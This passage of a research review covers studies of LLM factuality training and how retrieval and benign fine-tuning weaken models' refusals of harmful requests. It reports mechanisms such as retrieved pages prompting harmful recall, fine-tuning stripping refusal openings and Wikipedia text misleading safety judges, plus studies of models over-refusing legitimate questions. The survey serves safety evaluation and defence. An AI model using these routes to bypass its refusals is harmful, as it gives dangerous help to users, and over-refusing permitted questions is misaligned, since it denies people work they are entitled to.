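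Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts left it at 29.5%. The researchers also trained on one question set and tested on another. Accuracy rose for every pair except those involving SimpleQA, a hard set on which the untrained models scored only about 5% or less.

The most useful training questions were those the model had answered wrongly in all 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on the full set. This seems to contradict Gekhman and colleagues, who found that training on unknown facts did harm. But they used fine-tuning, which makes the model produce the correct answer even if it would never have given it, while reinforcement learning rewards an answer only after the model has produced it. Reinforcement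 learning can therefore make a correct answer more common if it appears once in several hundred attempts, but not if it never appears.

This approach also avoids the trade-off between accuracy and how much the model says, since the model gives one short answer to every question both before and after training. Some of the gain may come from clearer answers, though. The language model that marked the answers never accepted a wrong one in a sample of 200, but its agreement with people rose from 89% before training to 95% after, so it must have rejected more correct answers from the untrained models.

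Yang and colleagues also tested larger models. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 34.6% to 49.6% for Qwen2.5-72B, about as much as for smaller models. This shows that the method works at that size, but they trained and tested the larger models only on Natural Questions, so we can't tell whether the gains carry over to other question sets. All the question sets cover general knowledge, so even the smaller models' results are weak evidence about whether gains carry over between specialist subjects, such as from medicine to tax.

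### Long answers in 2026

Attempts to make long answers more accurate have had less success. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods and compared the resulting models on the same tests. Four of the models still wrote long biographies, with 24 to 30 claims each, but none of the four had a higher share of supported claims than the original model. The fifth, trained with a method called FAITH, had the highest share, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the original model, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with the original model's 12.

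One method's reward counted any supported claim, whether or not it answered the question, so the model could increase its reward by adding true but irrelevant statements. Amatya and colleagues trained each model once, with less computing than the original papers, and longer training might give better results. They did not test Newman's method, but one of the five methods they tested, FLAME, also trains the model on its own writing. The FLAME model's biographies were only slightly shorter than the untrained model's and no more accurate. This makes it more likely that much of the gain from Newman's method came from the model saying less.

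In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward Google's Gemma-3-12B for correcting or withdrawing its own doubtful claims on questions about biology, law, economics, history and other subjects. The trained model by itself made 10% fewer false claims, while the number of claims per answer fell only from 63.6 to 63.4.

Their headline 58% reduction comes from a larger system, in which probes flag doubtful claims as the model writes and prompt it to reconsider them. Corrections go into the text before the model continues. The probes still missed about 44% of the false claims. The training questions covered the same range of subjects as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to a subject left out of training.

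### A test that would settle more

None of these studies trains a large current model for accuracy in one specialist field and tests it in another. An experiment could settle the question by training one copy of such a model on medicine and another on tax, then giving both the same tax questions. A third copy would train on medical text of the same length from which software had removed claims at random. Each model would have to make a fixed number of claims, so that none could score better by writing less. Tax specialists would judge whether each claim was true and how specific it was, because vague claims are easier to get right. The models would then answer the questions again with permission to decline, to show whether they declined the ones they had previously got wrong.

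The copies trained on medicine and tax would give the transfer ratio, and the copy trained on randomly filtered text would help explain it. If the medically trained copy gets more tax claims right than the copy trained on randomly filtered text, choosing true medical claims for the training text has made the model more accurate about tax. If the two do equally well, choosing true claims did not improve accuracy about tax, and the tax office could look for a cheaper way to get the same style of answer.

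## Whether retrieval makes models safer with harmful requests

Supporters of retrieval might expect a trusted corpus to reduce misuse as well as errors. If the documents contain nothing dangerous and developers tell the model to use only them, its answers should contain nothing dangerous either.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested this expectation on eleven models. Retrieval made most of them less safe.

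### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

An and colleagues took 5,592 harmful questions from existing safety tests, covering 16 kinds of risk from malware to misinformation. For each question, the BM25 search algorithm retrieved the five top-ranked paragraphs from about 20 million in English Wikipedia. The models answered each question once without the paragraphs, once with instructions to use only the paragraphs, and once with permission to add their own knowledge to them. Llama Guard 2, a model trained for this task, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

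Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with retrieval. It gave unsafe answers in all 16 risk categories, up from seven without documents. Eight of the eleven models changed markedly. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge made almost no difference.

Most of the documents were harmless. Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B checked each set of five paragraphs, and 94.7% of the sets contained nothing that both judges marked as unsafe. That figure may be a little high, because a dangerous paragraph passed if either judge missed it. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for some of the models:

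| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents raised the risk of an unsafe answer to a given question the most, but they were rare. About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when the retrieved documents had passed the safety check.

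An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as using a document on how to counter climate-change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own training, even when told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a model given sources is more inclined to help because safety training covers direct questions but not summarising sources.

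The low rate that makes Gemma-7B seem like an exception is misleading, because the model often failed to find the answer whether or not the question was harmful. It declined to answer 22.2% of 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the supplied paragraphs, while no other model declined more than 5%.

### The four conditions of RAG-Safety-Bench

When a model gives an unsafe answer after an ordinary search, it is unclear whether the cause was what the documents contained or merely having documents. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) skipped the search and chose the documents directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles on dangerous subjects and wrote harmful questions that the articles would help answer. The experiment used 346 of these questions in 20 categories, including violence, fraud, cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm.

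Five open models answered every question under four conditions:

1. No documents.
2. The article that contains the answer.
3. Articles on the same subject that do not contain the answer, usually three.
4. Random articles on harmless subjects, again usually three.

GPT-4.1-mini rated the article in the second condition as answering the question fully in 58% of cases and partly in the rest, and the related articles as never answering it.

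Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether each response gave the specific information requested. Its verdicts matched those of two human annotators on 95% and 96% of a sample of 100. High accuracy is a bad result here, except in the first column of figures, which comes from a separate test on 1,000 harmless questions:

| Model | Harmless questions, with the answer | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Random articles |
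|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

When a document contained the answer to a harmful question, every model became far more likely to give it. Even Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, the two most cautious models, answered about two in five of these questions.

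Three automated safety judges also voted on whether each response was harmful. They too found harmful responses most often when a document contained the answer, though the harm rates were lower than the accuracy rates. The judges rated as harmless some accurate answers about historical events and nonviolent crimes, and others in which the model had added that the information was for educational purposes only.

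Indira Saravanan and Fraser expected the models that used documents best on harmless questions to also give the most accurate harmful answers. Instead, the correlation was −0.70, and they suggest that more capable models may also have better safeguards. With only five models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.98 to +0.48. Leaving out Phi-4 changes the correlation to −0.50. The result is too weak to show whether more capable models are safer.

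### Three explanations for the loss of safety

The conditions help to separate three explanations. The document may supply an answer the model did not know or would not have given. A document on a related topic may prompt the model to recall dangerous information from its training. Or any long text in the prompt may weaken refusal, perhaps because most safety training uses short prompts. Each predicts a different pattern of harm compared with no documents:

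| Explanation | Article with the answer | Related articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document supplies the answer | More | Same | Same |
| A related topic prompts recall | More | More | Same |
| Long context weakens refusal | More | More | More |

Random articles produced the safest responses from every model, which is evidence against long context being the only cause. But the test covered only short and moderate lengths. Each article was cut off at 12,000 characters, so three articles came to at most about 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The three random articles in one published example came to only about 2,000. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents with up to 200,000 tokens of added text, and some models refused more often while others refused less. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that most models still refuse plainly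 stated harmful requests in long contexts.

The instructions also complicate the comparison. When the researchers supplied documents, they told the models to use only those documents, so a model that received articles about birds had a reason unrelated to safety to decline a harmful request. That could have hidden a drop in refusals made for safety reasons.

The first explanation fits most of the results. With related articles, judged harm was about the same as or lower than with no documents for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, and slightly higher but still very low for Phi-4. Only Qwen-2.5-7B clearly fits the second explanation.

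### Why Qwen is the exception

Qwen ranked third of the five models for safety when it had no documents, but last when it was given related articles. On one question, about spreading a chemical agent, it refused when it had no documents. Given related articles, it said they did not contain the answer but still listed steps. Given random articles, it said only that they did not contain the answer.

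Related articles only slightly increased how often Qwen gave the specific information requested, from 15.9% to 17.3%. Most of the additional harm must therefore have come from answers that were generally dangerous but lacked that information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser think Qwen's original training and safety training are the likely cause, but they did not test this.

A separate experiment also found that Qwen was unusually sensitive to the topic. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages. Some pages helped with the request and others argued or warned against it. The researchers told eight open models to fetch a page and respond on the basis of its contents, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance):

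| Model | No page | Page opposing the harm | Page enabling the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.10 | 2.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | 2.14 |
| Average of all eight | 1.80 | 2.25 | 2.91 |

A page that warned against the harm still raised the average harmfulness score by a quarter. With pages on unrelated subjects, the average was 1.72, about the same as with no page. The harmful details in the answers were often missing from the page, and masking the topic-specific words restored refusals. These results support the idea that a relevant page prompts at least some models to recall harmful information they had already learned.

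The three models tested in both studies behaved similarly in each. Opposing pages made Qwen2.5-7B much more harmful but had little or no effect on Gemma and Llama. Llama's score is hard to interpret, however, because 47% of its outputs were only a command to fetch the page. Harmfulness also rose clearly in the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen that Nawal and colleagues tested, but much less in the 32-billion version.

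### Where the two main studies disagree

An and colleagues found that safe documents made most models less safe. In RAG-Safety-Bench, however, only one model in five became clearly less safe when given related articles that did not contain the answer.

The studies may disagree partly because they defined a safe document differently. An and colleagues asked whether a paragraph was harmful, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked whether an article answered the question. A factual Wikipedia paragraph can pass the first test and still contain information a criminal needs. So for some of the unsafe answers that An and colleagues trace to safe documents, the document itself may have supplied the answer.

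The questions also differed. Claude wrote those in RAG-Safety-Bench from particular articles, and some asked for a detail from a named source that a model was unlikely to have memorized. An and colleagues used broader requests, such as step-by-step instructions for making malware, which a model can answer from general knowledge if it doesn't refuse, so recall would do more harm there. The studies also used different models, though some came from the same families, so we can't tell from them which explanation matters more. Researchers could find out by checking whether An and colleagues' documents contain the answers and running both sets of questions on the same models.

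In most of the studies, the models that were safest without documents also tended to be safest with them. Qwen was an exception, so developers cannot rely on this pattern.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models, because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Their largest model has 14 billion parameters. An and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, and retrieval affected them very differently. Nawal and colleagues ran six closed or larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. Opposing pages raised the harm scores of all six, but three rose by less than 0.1.

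The benchmark also uses only Wikipedia, so it does not show how a model behaves with a curated specialist corpus. Experts choose such a corpus for its accuracy and completeness, but it can still contain dangerous information. A poison centre's reference has to list toxic doses, and a bank's fraud manual has to explain how frauds work. When a model using such a corpus gets a harmful question in that field, its situation could resemble the condition in which a document contains the answer.

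The benchmark also omits medical and legal advice, because whether such advice is harmful depends heavily on context. An and colleagues did include legal and financial advice among their risks, but they point out that a system built on statutes may properly answer legal questions. A general safety test could therefore mark a law firm's research tool as unsafe for answering them. The benchmark also doesn't measure harm to patients from wrong or incomplete clinical answers.

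### Lacking an answer is different from refusing

If a model abstains because its documents don't cover a harmful question, adding a document that covers it removes the reason to decline. A model should refuse a harmful question whatever its documents contain. Almanac's high score on hostile prompts came from abstention, as did part of the safety of the random-article condition.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the declined answers by reason. Declines for lack of information generally became more common with related articles, and even more common with random ones. In one case, Phi-4 refused a question about causing fatal accidents and suggested sources of support. When it had random articles, it replied only that they covered gardening and plants. Neither response gave dangerous information, but only the first told the user that the request was dangerous, which could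 matter to someone asking about self-harm.

The sorting agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time. Most disagreements involved answers that opened with an apology for lacking information and then gave some anyway. A program that searches for apologies would count these answers as safe.

Retrieved documents can also make models refuse too often. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that unhelpful documents led models to decline questions they could have answered. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) mixed harmful passages into the documents for harmless questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of those questions, while an older Qwen model refused 4.7%. Llama was most likely to refuse chemical questions, followed by medical and legal ones. Most of the test prompts contained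 harmful passages, so an ordinary user would see far fewer refusals, though a toxicologist whose corpus contains many dangerous facts might see many.

### Automated judges disagree

The safety figures in these studies depend on automated judges. The three in RAG-Safety-Bench were LlamaGuard-3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, and a response counted as harmful if at least two of them flagged it. The researchers measured agreement between pairs of judges with Cohen's kappa:

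κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

LlamaGuard flagged 14.1% of responses and ShieldGemma 16.9%. Two judges that pass most responses will often agree by chance, here about 74% of the time. If they agreed on 86% of responses, kappa would be (0.86 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46. The actual kappas were 0.66 for LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma.

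The three judges disagreed most when results were split by subject. On questions about fraud, LlamaGuard flagged 14.8% of responses, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, and fraud doesn't fit well under any of them. A bank that relied on ShieldGemma would therefore miss nearly all harmful responses about fraud, the harm that concerns it most. However, ShieldGemma flagged chemical-weapons answers about twice as often as LlamaGuard did. The main pattern across the four conditions was much the same for all three judges, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than any single rate.

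Retrieved documents can also mislead a model that judges safety. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five such judges on harmful questions with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the judges assessed answers instead of questions, 8.4% of verdicts changed. A single passage caused most of the effect. On harmless questions, most of the changes corrected false alarms, so the Wikipedia text seems to make judges more likely to choose "safe". Telling the judges to ignore the passages helped only a little, so developers would do better not to show them the passages.

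### Models that run their own searches

A search agent is a model that decides when to search and what to search for, often several times before it answers. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with agents built on them that searched Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without search, 68% with Wikipedia, and 55% and 82% with two web agents. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% without search, 85% with Wikipedia, and 89% and 85% on the web. Searching the web therefore did not consistently reduce refusals more than searching Wikipedia.

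Refusal rates sometimes fell without a large increase in harm. Llama-3.2-3B refused 98% of the same requests without search and 86% with Wikipedia, but its safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5. Yu and colleagues also improved the agent's search queries, which raised the share of needed documents it found in a separate test from 16.8% to 49.7% but hardly changed its safety. Retrieving a single document was enough to cause most of the loss in safety.

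These agents were also instructed to search and summarise, which could have weakened refusal even without the documents. Nawal and colleagues separated the two effects. The average harm score was 1.80 with no page, 2.47 when the page was simply in the prompt, and 2.66 when the model fetched the same page itself. Adding the page to the prompt therefore produced about three-quarters of the rise. When the model fetched the page before seeing the harmful request, the score was 2.44. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it.

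Being able to choose whether to search gives an agent some protection. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, compared agents with systems that retrieve documents for every question. The share of harmful answers on 313 harmful requests was:

| Model | No search | Always retrieves | Chooses when to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
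| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo 8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

Across the agents, harmful answers were most common when the model had written an unsafe search query. This doesn't prove that the search caused the harmful answers, because a model that was going to comply with a harmful request anyway would both search for dangerous material and write a dangerous answer.

### Filtering documents and training the model

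Removing dangerous documents should work well when they are the only source of the answer. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B gave accurate harmful answers to 41.3% of questions when it was given text containing the answer, and to 4.3% when it was given related articles instead. Filtering would have helped much less in the study by An and colleagues, where removing every document the judges marked as unsafe would probably have lowered Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses only from 9.2% to about 8%.

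Filters also miss many of the documents they should catch. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled harm, and it also flagged 18.8% of the pages that opposed it. When given the harmful request together with the page, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. But it flagged only 35.0% when a neutral request for a summary replaced the harmful one, so its decisions depended mainly on the request. Someone who hides their purpose could therefore still get the page. Models given summaries of the pages, or only the most relevant passages, were also more harmful than they were with no page.

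Zhan and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent to answer questions accurately, which raised its share of harmful answers from 27.3% to 36.3%. They then tried two filters on the agent. Removing unsafe documents lowered the share to 35.2%, and blocking unsafe searches lowered it to 31.1%.

They then trained the agent for accuracy and safety together. It earned rewards for correct answers to ordinary questions and for safe, helpful responses to harmful ones, plus a small reward for each safe search query and a small penalty for each unsafe one. The share of harmful answers fell to 0.2%, while accuracy on trivia stayed at 54.9%. The agent also ran searches on 4.9% of harmful requests instead of 68.6%.

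GPT-OSS-20B scored safety during both training and testing, so the agent may have learned some of that model's scoring tendencies. The method also worked less well on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, which still gave harmful answers to 15.0% of the same requests and to 48.9% of a set written to get around safeguards. Zhan and colleagues searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where dangerous details are less common than on the open web or in a toxicology manual.

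## Whether specialist training preserves safety

Like retrieval, fine-tuning can make harmful answers more likely. Fine-tuning does this by changing weights that safety training set earlier. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on thousands of harmless medical answers could end up with one that is more likely to help a user poison someone.

### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this can happen without anyone intending it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5. The share that received the worst score rose every time:

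| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Researchers have suggested two explanations for why further training can weaken safety. New training may overwrite what the model learned in safety training, or thousands of examples of doing as asked may lead the model to favor being helpful over avoiding harm. Later research points to a third possibility, that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. A refusal usually opens with something like "I can't". Training on examples that always begin by answering could remove that opening, and with it most of the model's tendency to refuse.

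Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety was weakest after training. Adding 500 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Training settings that made larger, more abrupt updates to the weights generally reduced safety more.

Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, so these results don't show what medical or legal texts would do.

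### Three small models in three fields

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) trained three small models on clean or deliberately misleading data from healthcare, law and finance, using four training methods. He ran each combination three times, for a total of 216 runs. The misleading data had no consistent effect.

He measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The score is the share of probability that the model assigns to the true options. To measure harmful compliance, he gave each model 200 harmful requests and used a program to search the start of each answer for refusal phrases. The program counted every answer without one as compliance, even if the answer was useless.

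Two of the models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, had learned to refuse most harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data changed them as follows:

| Model | Field | Change in TruthfulQA | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Healthcare | −0.069 | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Law | −0.008 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Finance | −0.056 | 1.5% | 4.3% |
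| Llama 3.2 1B | Healthcare | −0.026 | 8.5% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Law | +0.022 | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Finance | +0.021 | 8.5% | 11.2% |

Including the runs on misleading data, compliance rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Truthfulness and refusal did not always change in the same direction. After legal training, Llama was slightly more truthful but also slightly more compliant, so a developer who checked only one of these could miss a change in the other. The third model, TinyLlama, complied with all 200 requests before any specialist training, so its compliance could not rise.

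None of the three protective methods lowered compliance in the two safer models. The first, preference training, shows the model pairs of answers and rewards it for favouring the better one. For each pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵐ))

Here m measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer and away from the other. If the model has learned nothing, m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The loss stayed at about 0.693 throughout, so the test was of training that had little or no effect.

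The second method, safety replay, mixes safety examples into the specialist data. It raised compliance by a further 9.6 points on average, and by 44.7 points for Gemma in healthcare. Results also varied widely between runs. Gemma's compliance after financial training with replay was 2%, 15% and 69.5% in the three runs. The last method trains a separate safety correction and adds it to the specialist one. Compliance barely changed, but Gemma's TruthfulQA score fell by another 0.038.

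The safety examples may explain these failures. They came from a general set of preferred answers, most of which were helpful replies rather than refusals. Training Gemma on such examples alone raised its compliance from 1.5% to 24.5%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what training on well-chosen refusals could have done.

### A false collapse in safety

The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported that Llama's rate of harmful compliance after legal training was 70.2%, mostly because of a scoring error. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" typed with a straight apostrophe. Llama often used a curly one, and the program counted those refusals as harmful compliance. After Paramkusham made the program treat the two characters alike, the rate fell to 10.2%, and the rate before training fell from 13.0% to 8.5%.

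Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, found a similar problem when using a language model to judge safety. When they trimmed the opening words from a medical model's answers, its safety score fell from 0.99 to 0.96. In 17 of the 24 answers newly judged unsafe, the trimming had cut off the refusal. The drop is about as large as the average rise in compliance across Paramkusham's two safer models, so small changes in safety scores need checking by hand.

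Even the corrected results may not apply to larger models, whose other behaviour might change less when they learn a field. Paramkusham's models have only 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters. He also ran no significance tests and used only direct requests, without the tricks people use to get around refusals.

### When the specialist data is unsafe

Real specialist data can be harmful. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 online exchanges between patients and doctors. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 27.68% of the doctors' answers as relatively safe for patients. The ratings covered harmful advice, overconfident diagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation and stigma, so they mainly concern the safety of advice rather than resistance to misuse.

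GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote 45,000 answers to make them safer, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites. The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters on mixtures of a safety-oriented set, made up mostly of rewrites, and unscreened originals. Another model judged the trained models' answers to patients' questions:

| Share of safety-oriented data | Llama: safe answers | Llama: medical score | Qwen: safe answers | Qwen: medical score |
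|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 19.9% | 69.7% | 33.5% |
| 50% | 55.6% | 21.3% | 78.5% | 34.2% |
| 100% | 74.7% | 19.8% | 86.3% | 33.0% |

Safety improved greatly with almost no loss of medical ability. However, the rewriting instructions named the same five risks that the safety test covers, so the models were in effect trained for the test. The table also compares the mixtures only with one another, not with the models before specialist training, so it doesn't show whether even the best mixture preserved all of the models' original safety.

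Rewriting and reviewing every answer is expensive, so Shi and colleagues also tried to find the safe ones automatically. They built a pool of 20,000 rewritten answers and 5,000 risky originals. Their method assigns each answer a weight and adjusts it during training, using the clinician-reviewed answers as a guide. It then keeps the 80% of answers with the highest weights, so a perfect selection would drop exactly the 5,000 risky ones.

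Llama gave safe answers 69.3% of the time after training on the examples the method selected, and 57.3% after training on the whole pool. But training on a random 80% of the pool raised the rate to 62.9%, even though a random selection should contain the same proportion of risky answers as the whole pool. Training on fewer examples may have done less damage, or scores may vary by several points between runs. Either explanation would make the method's 4.6-point lead over the next best method less convincing.

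### Teaching a medical model to refuse

In *Towards Safe Large Language Models for Medicine*, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for medical misuse, now known as MedSafetyBench, around the American Medical Association's nine principles of medical ethics. The version in this paper has 900 harmful requests, such as how to pressure a patient into unnecessary surgery, and another 900 paired with safe responses for training. GPT-3.5 scored answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

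Six medical models, including Meditron and Med42, readily complied with harmful requests, both medical and general. Medical training may not have caused this, because the general models they were built on had no safety training either. Some of the requests were also fairly mild. One asked for humorous comparisons between a patient's symptoms and fictional characters, and Med42 compared a cough to the old man in the film *Up*.

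Fine-tuning medical models on safe responses made them much less likely to comply with harmful medical requests. It also made them safer on general harmful requests, such as those involving phishing or terrorism. This is some of the most direct evidence that safety training in one field can change behaviour outside it.

The transfer may be quite shallow. A typical safe response, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist", suits a request for a phishing email just as well as one for a fake medical licence. The scoring scale also doesn't penalise excessive refusal, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Han and colleagues showed that refusals spread, but not that learning to recognise a dangerous drug dose helps a model recognise a reckless investment.

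### Restoring safety in eight fields

LoRA fine-tuning saves its changes to a model in a separate file called an adapter, which developers can publish for others to use. Someone who downloads an adapter for legal work usually has neither its training data nor a way to tell whether a model using it will refuse harmful requests. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tried to repair such adapters by changing only their weights.

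They trained adapters in eight fields, including medicine, law, finance and chemistry, on seven base models. For each adapter, they trained a second one on the same specialist data plus a general safety dataset. Harmful prompts succeeded 69.8% of the time with the ordinary adapters and 1.4% of the time with those trained on the safety data. The base models had never learned to refuse, so the comparison doesn't show whether specialist training erodes existing safety. It does show that one set of general safety examples can work across many fields. Paramkusham's failed replay had used mostly helpful answers, which may be why it did so much worse.

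The repair system learned from these pairs how to turn an unsafe adapter's weights into safer ones. One part makes small corrections and another makes large ones, and a third sets the mix:

repaired weights = (1 − g) × small correction + g × large correction

Each term on the right is a full set of corrected weights, and g lies between 0 and 1. A high g favours safety but can erase specialist knowledge. The system reduced the share of harmful prompts that succeeded from about 70% to 13%, while its answers to ordinary specialist questions stayed about 88% similar to the original adapter's.

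After repair, models refused 96% of harmful questions in medicine and 77% in chemistry, but refusal rates in law and physics stayed much lower. Arazzi and colleagues say the low rates exaggerate the danger, because a gentler version of the system often answered harmful legal questions with irrelevant statutory text and physics questions with textbook constants. Chemistry was a harder problem because the knowledge that makes an answer expert can also make it dangerous. The gentler version refused only 40% of harmful chemistry questions and gave real information about synthesis in some of its other answers.

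The researchers also left each of three fields out of the system's training in turn, then used the system to repair adapters from that field. As scored by one automated judge, harmful prompts succeeded only 0.7 to 6.7 percentage points more often than when training had included the field. The largest increase was for Llama-3.1-8B. Repair had lowered that model's rate by about 60 points across all fields, so a 6.7-point loss would still leave a transfer ratio of nearly 0.9.

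The adapters' weights seem to support a different conclusion. The researchers compared the corrections that turned each unsafe adapter into its safe counterpart, using the cosine, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The average between fields was only 0.028. They conclude that what makes a medical adapter safe is almost unrelated to what makes a legal one safe. Comparing two corrections within medicine would test this better. If those were also nearly unrelated, the low figure would reflect how separately trained adapters differ in general, rather than a difference between the fields.

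Different changes to the weights can also produce the same behaviour. Repair shifted the models' internal representations of harmful prompts strongly along a single direction associated with refusal, and shifted those of harmless specialist questions much less. The general-skill view could therefore be right about refusal even if no single change to the weights works in every field.

Adapters published by other people were harder to repair. Across 14 of them, the share of harmful, coherent answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, and two got slightly worse.

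### Can a general model judge specialist risks?

Another approach is to have a general model with good safety training steer the specialist one as it writes. Gan and colleagues argue that this is unreliable because judging safety in a field takes the same knowledge as answering correctly. A general model with no knowledge of an interaction between two drugs can't tell a dangerous prescription from a sound one. Its steering may then make the answer both less accurate and less safe.

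Their main evidence concerns accuracy. They used general models to guide a mathematics model's choice of words as it solved school problems. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 27.7% with Qwen3-8B as the guide, but only to 76.1% with Llama-3.1-8B. Of the wrong outputs under Qwen's guidance, 84.8% contained the right answer, but Qwen had pushed the model to keep writing after it had finished. This failure to stop is weak evidence about whether Qwen could recognise a specialist danger.

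Gan and colleagues' method still uses a general model. The specialist model's internal states indicate when an answer may be unsafe, and the general model supplies the direction for steering it. This lowered the share of insecure code from 18% to 14% and raised a mathematics model's safe responses from 92% to 96%, although the safety questions for the mathematics model were not about mathematics. A medical model, MedGemma, was already at 99% and stayed there, so specialist training doesn't always leave a model unsafe. The researchers report no safety scores from before specialisation, so their results can't show how much safety any of the three models had lost.

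The argument also depends on the general model lacking the specialist knowledge. That is doubtful in medicine, where the strongest general models often match or beat specialist ones. A general model is more likely to lack knowledge of a hospital's private protocols or a newly discovered drug interaction.

### Wrong advice in one field and bad behaviour in others

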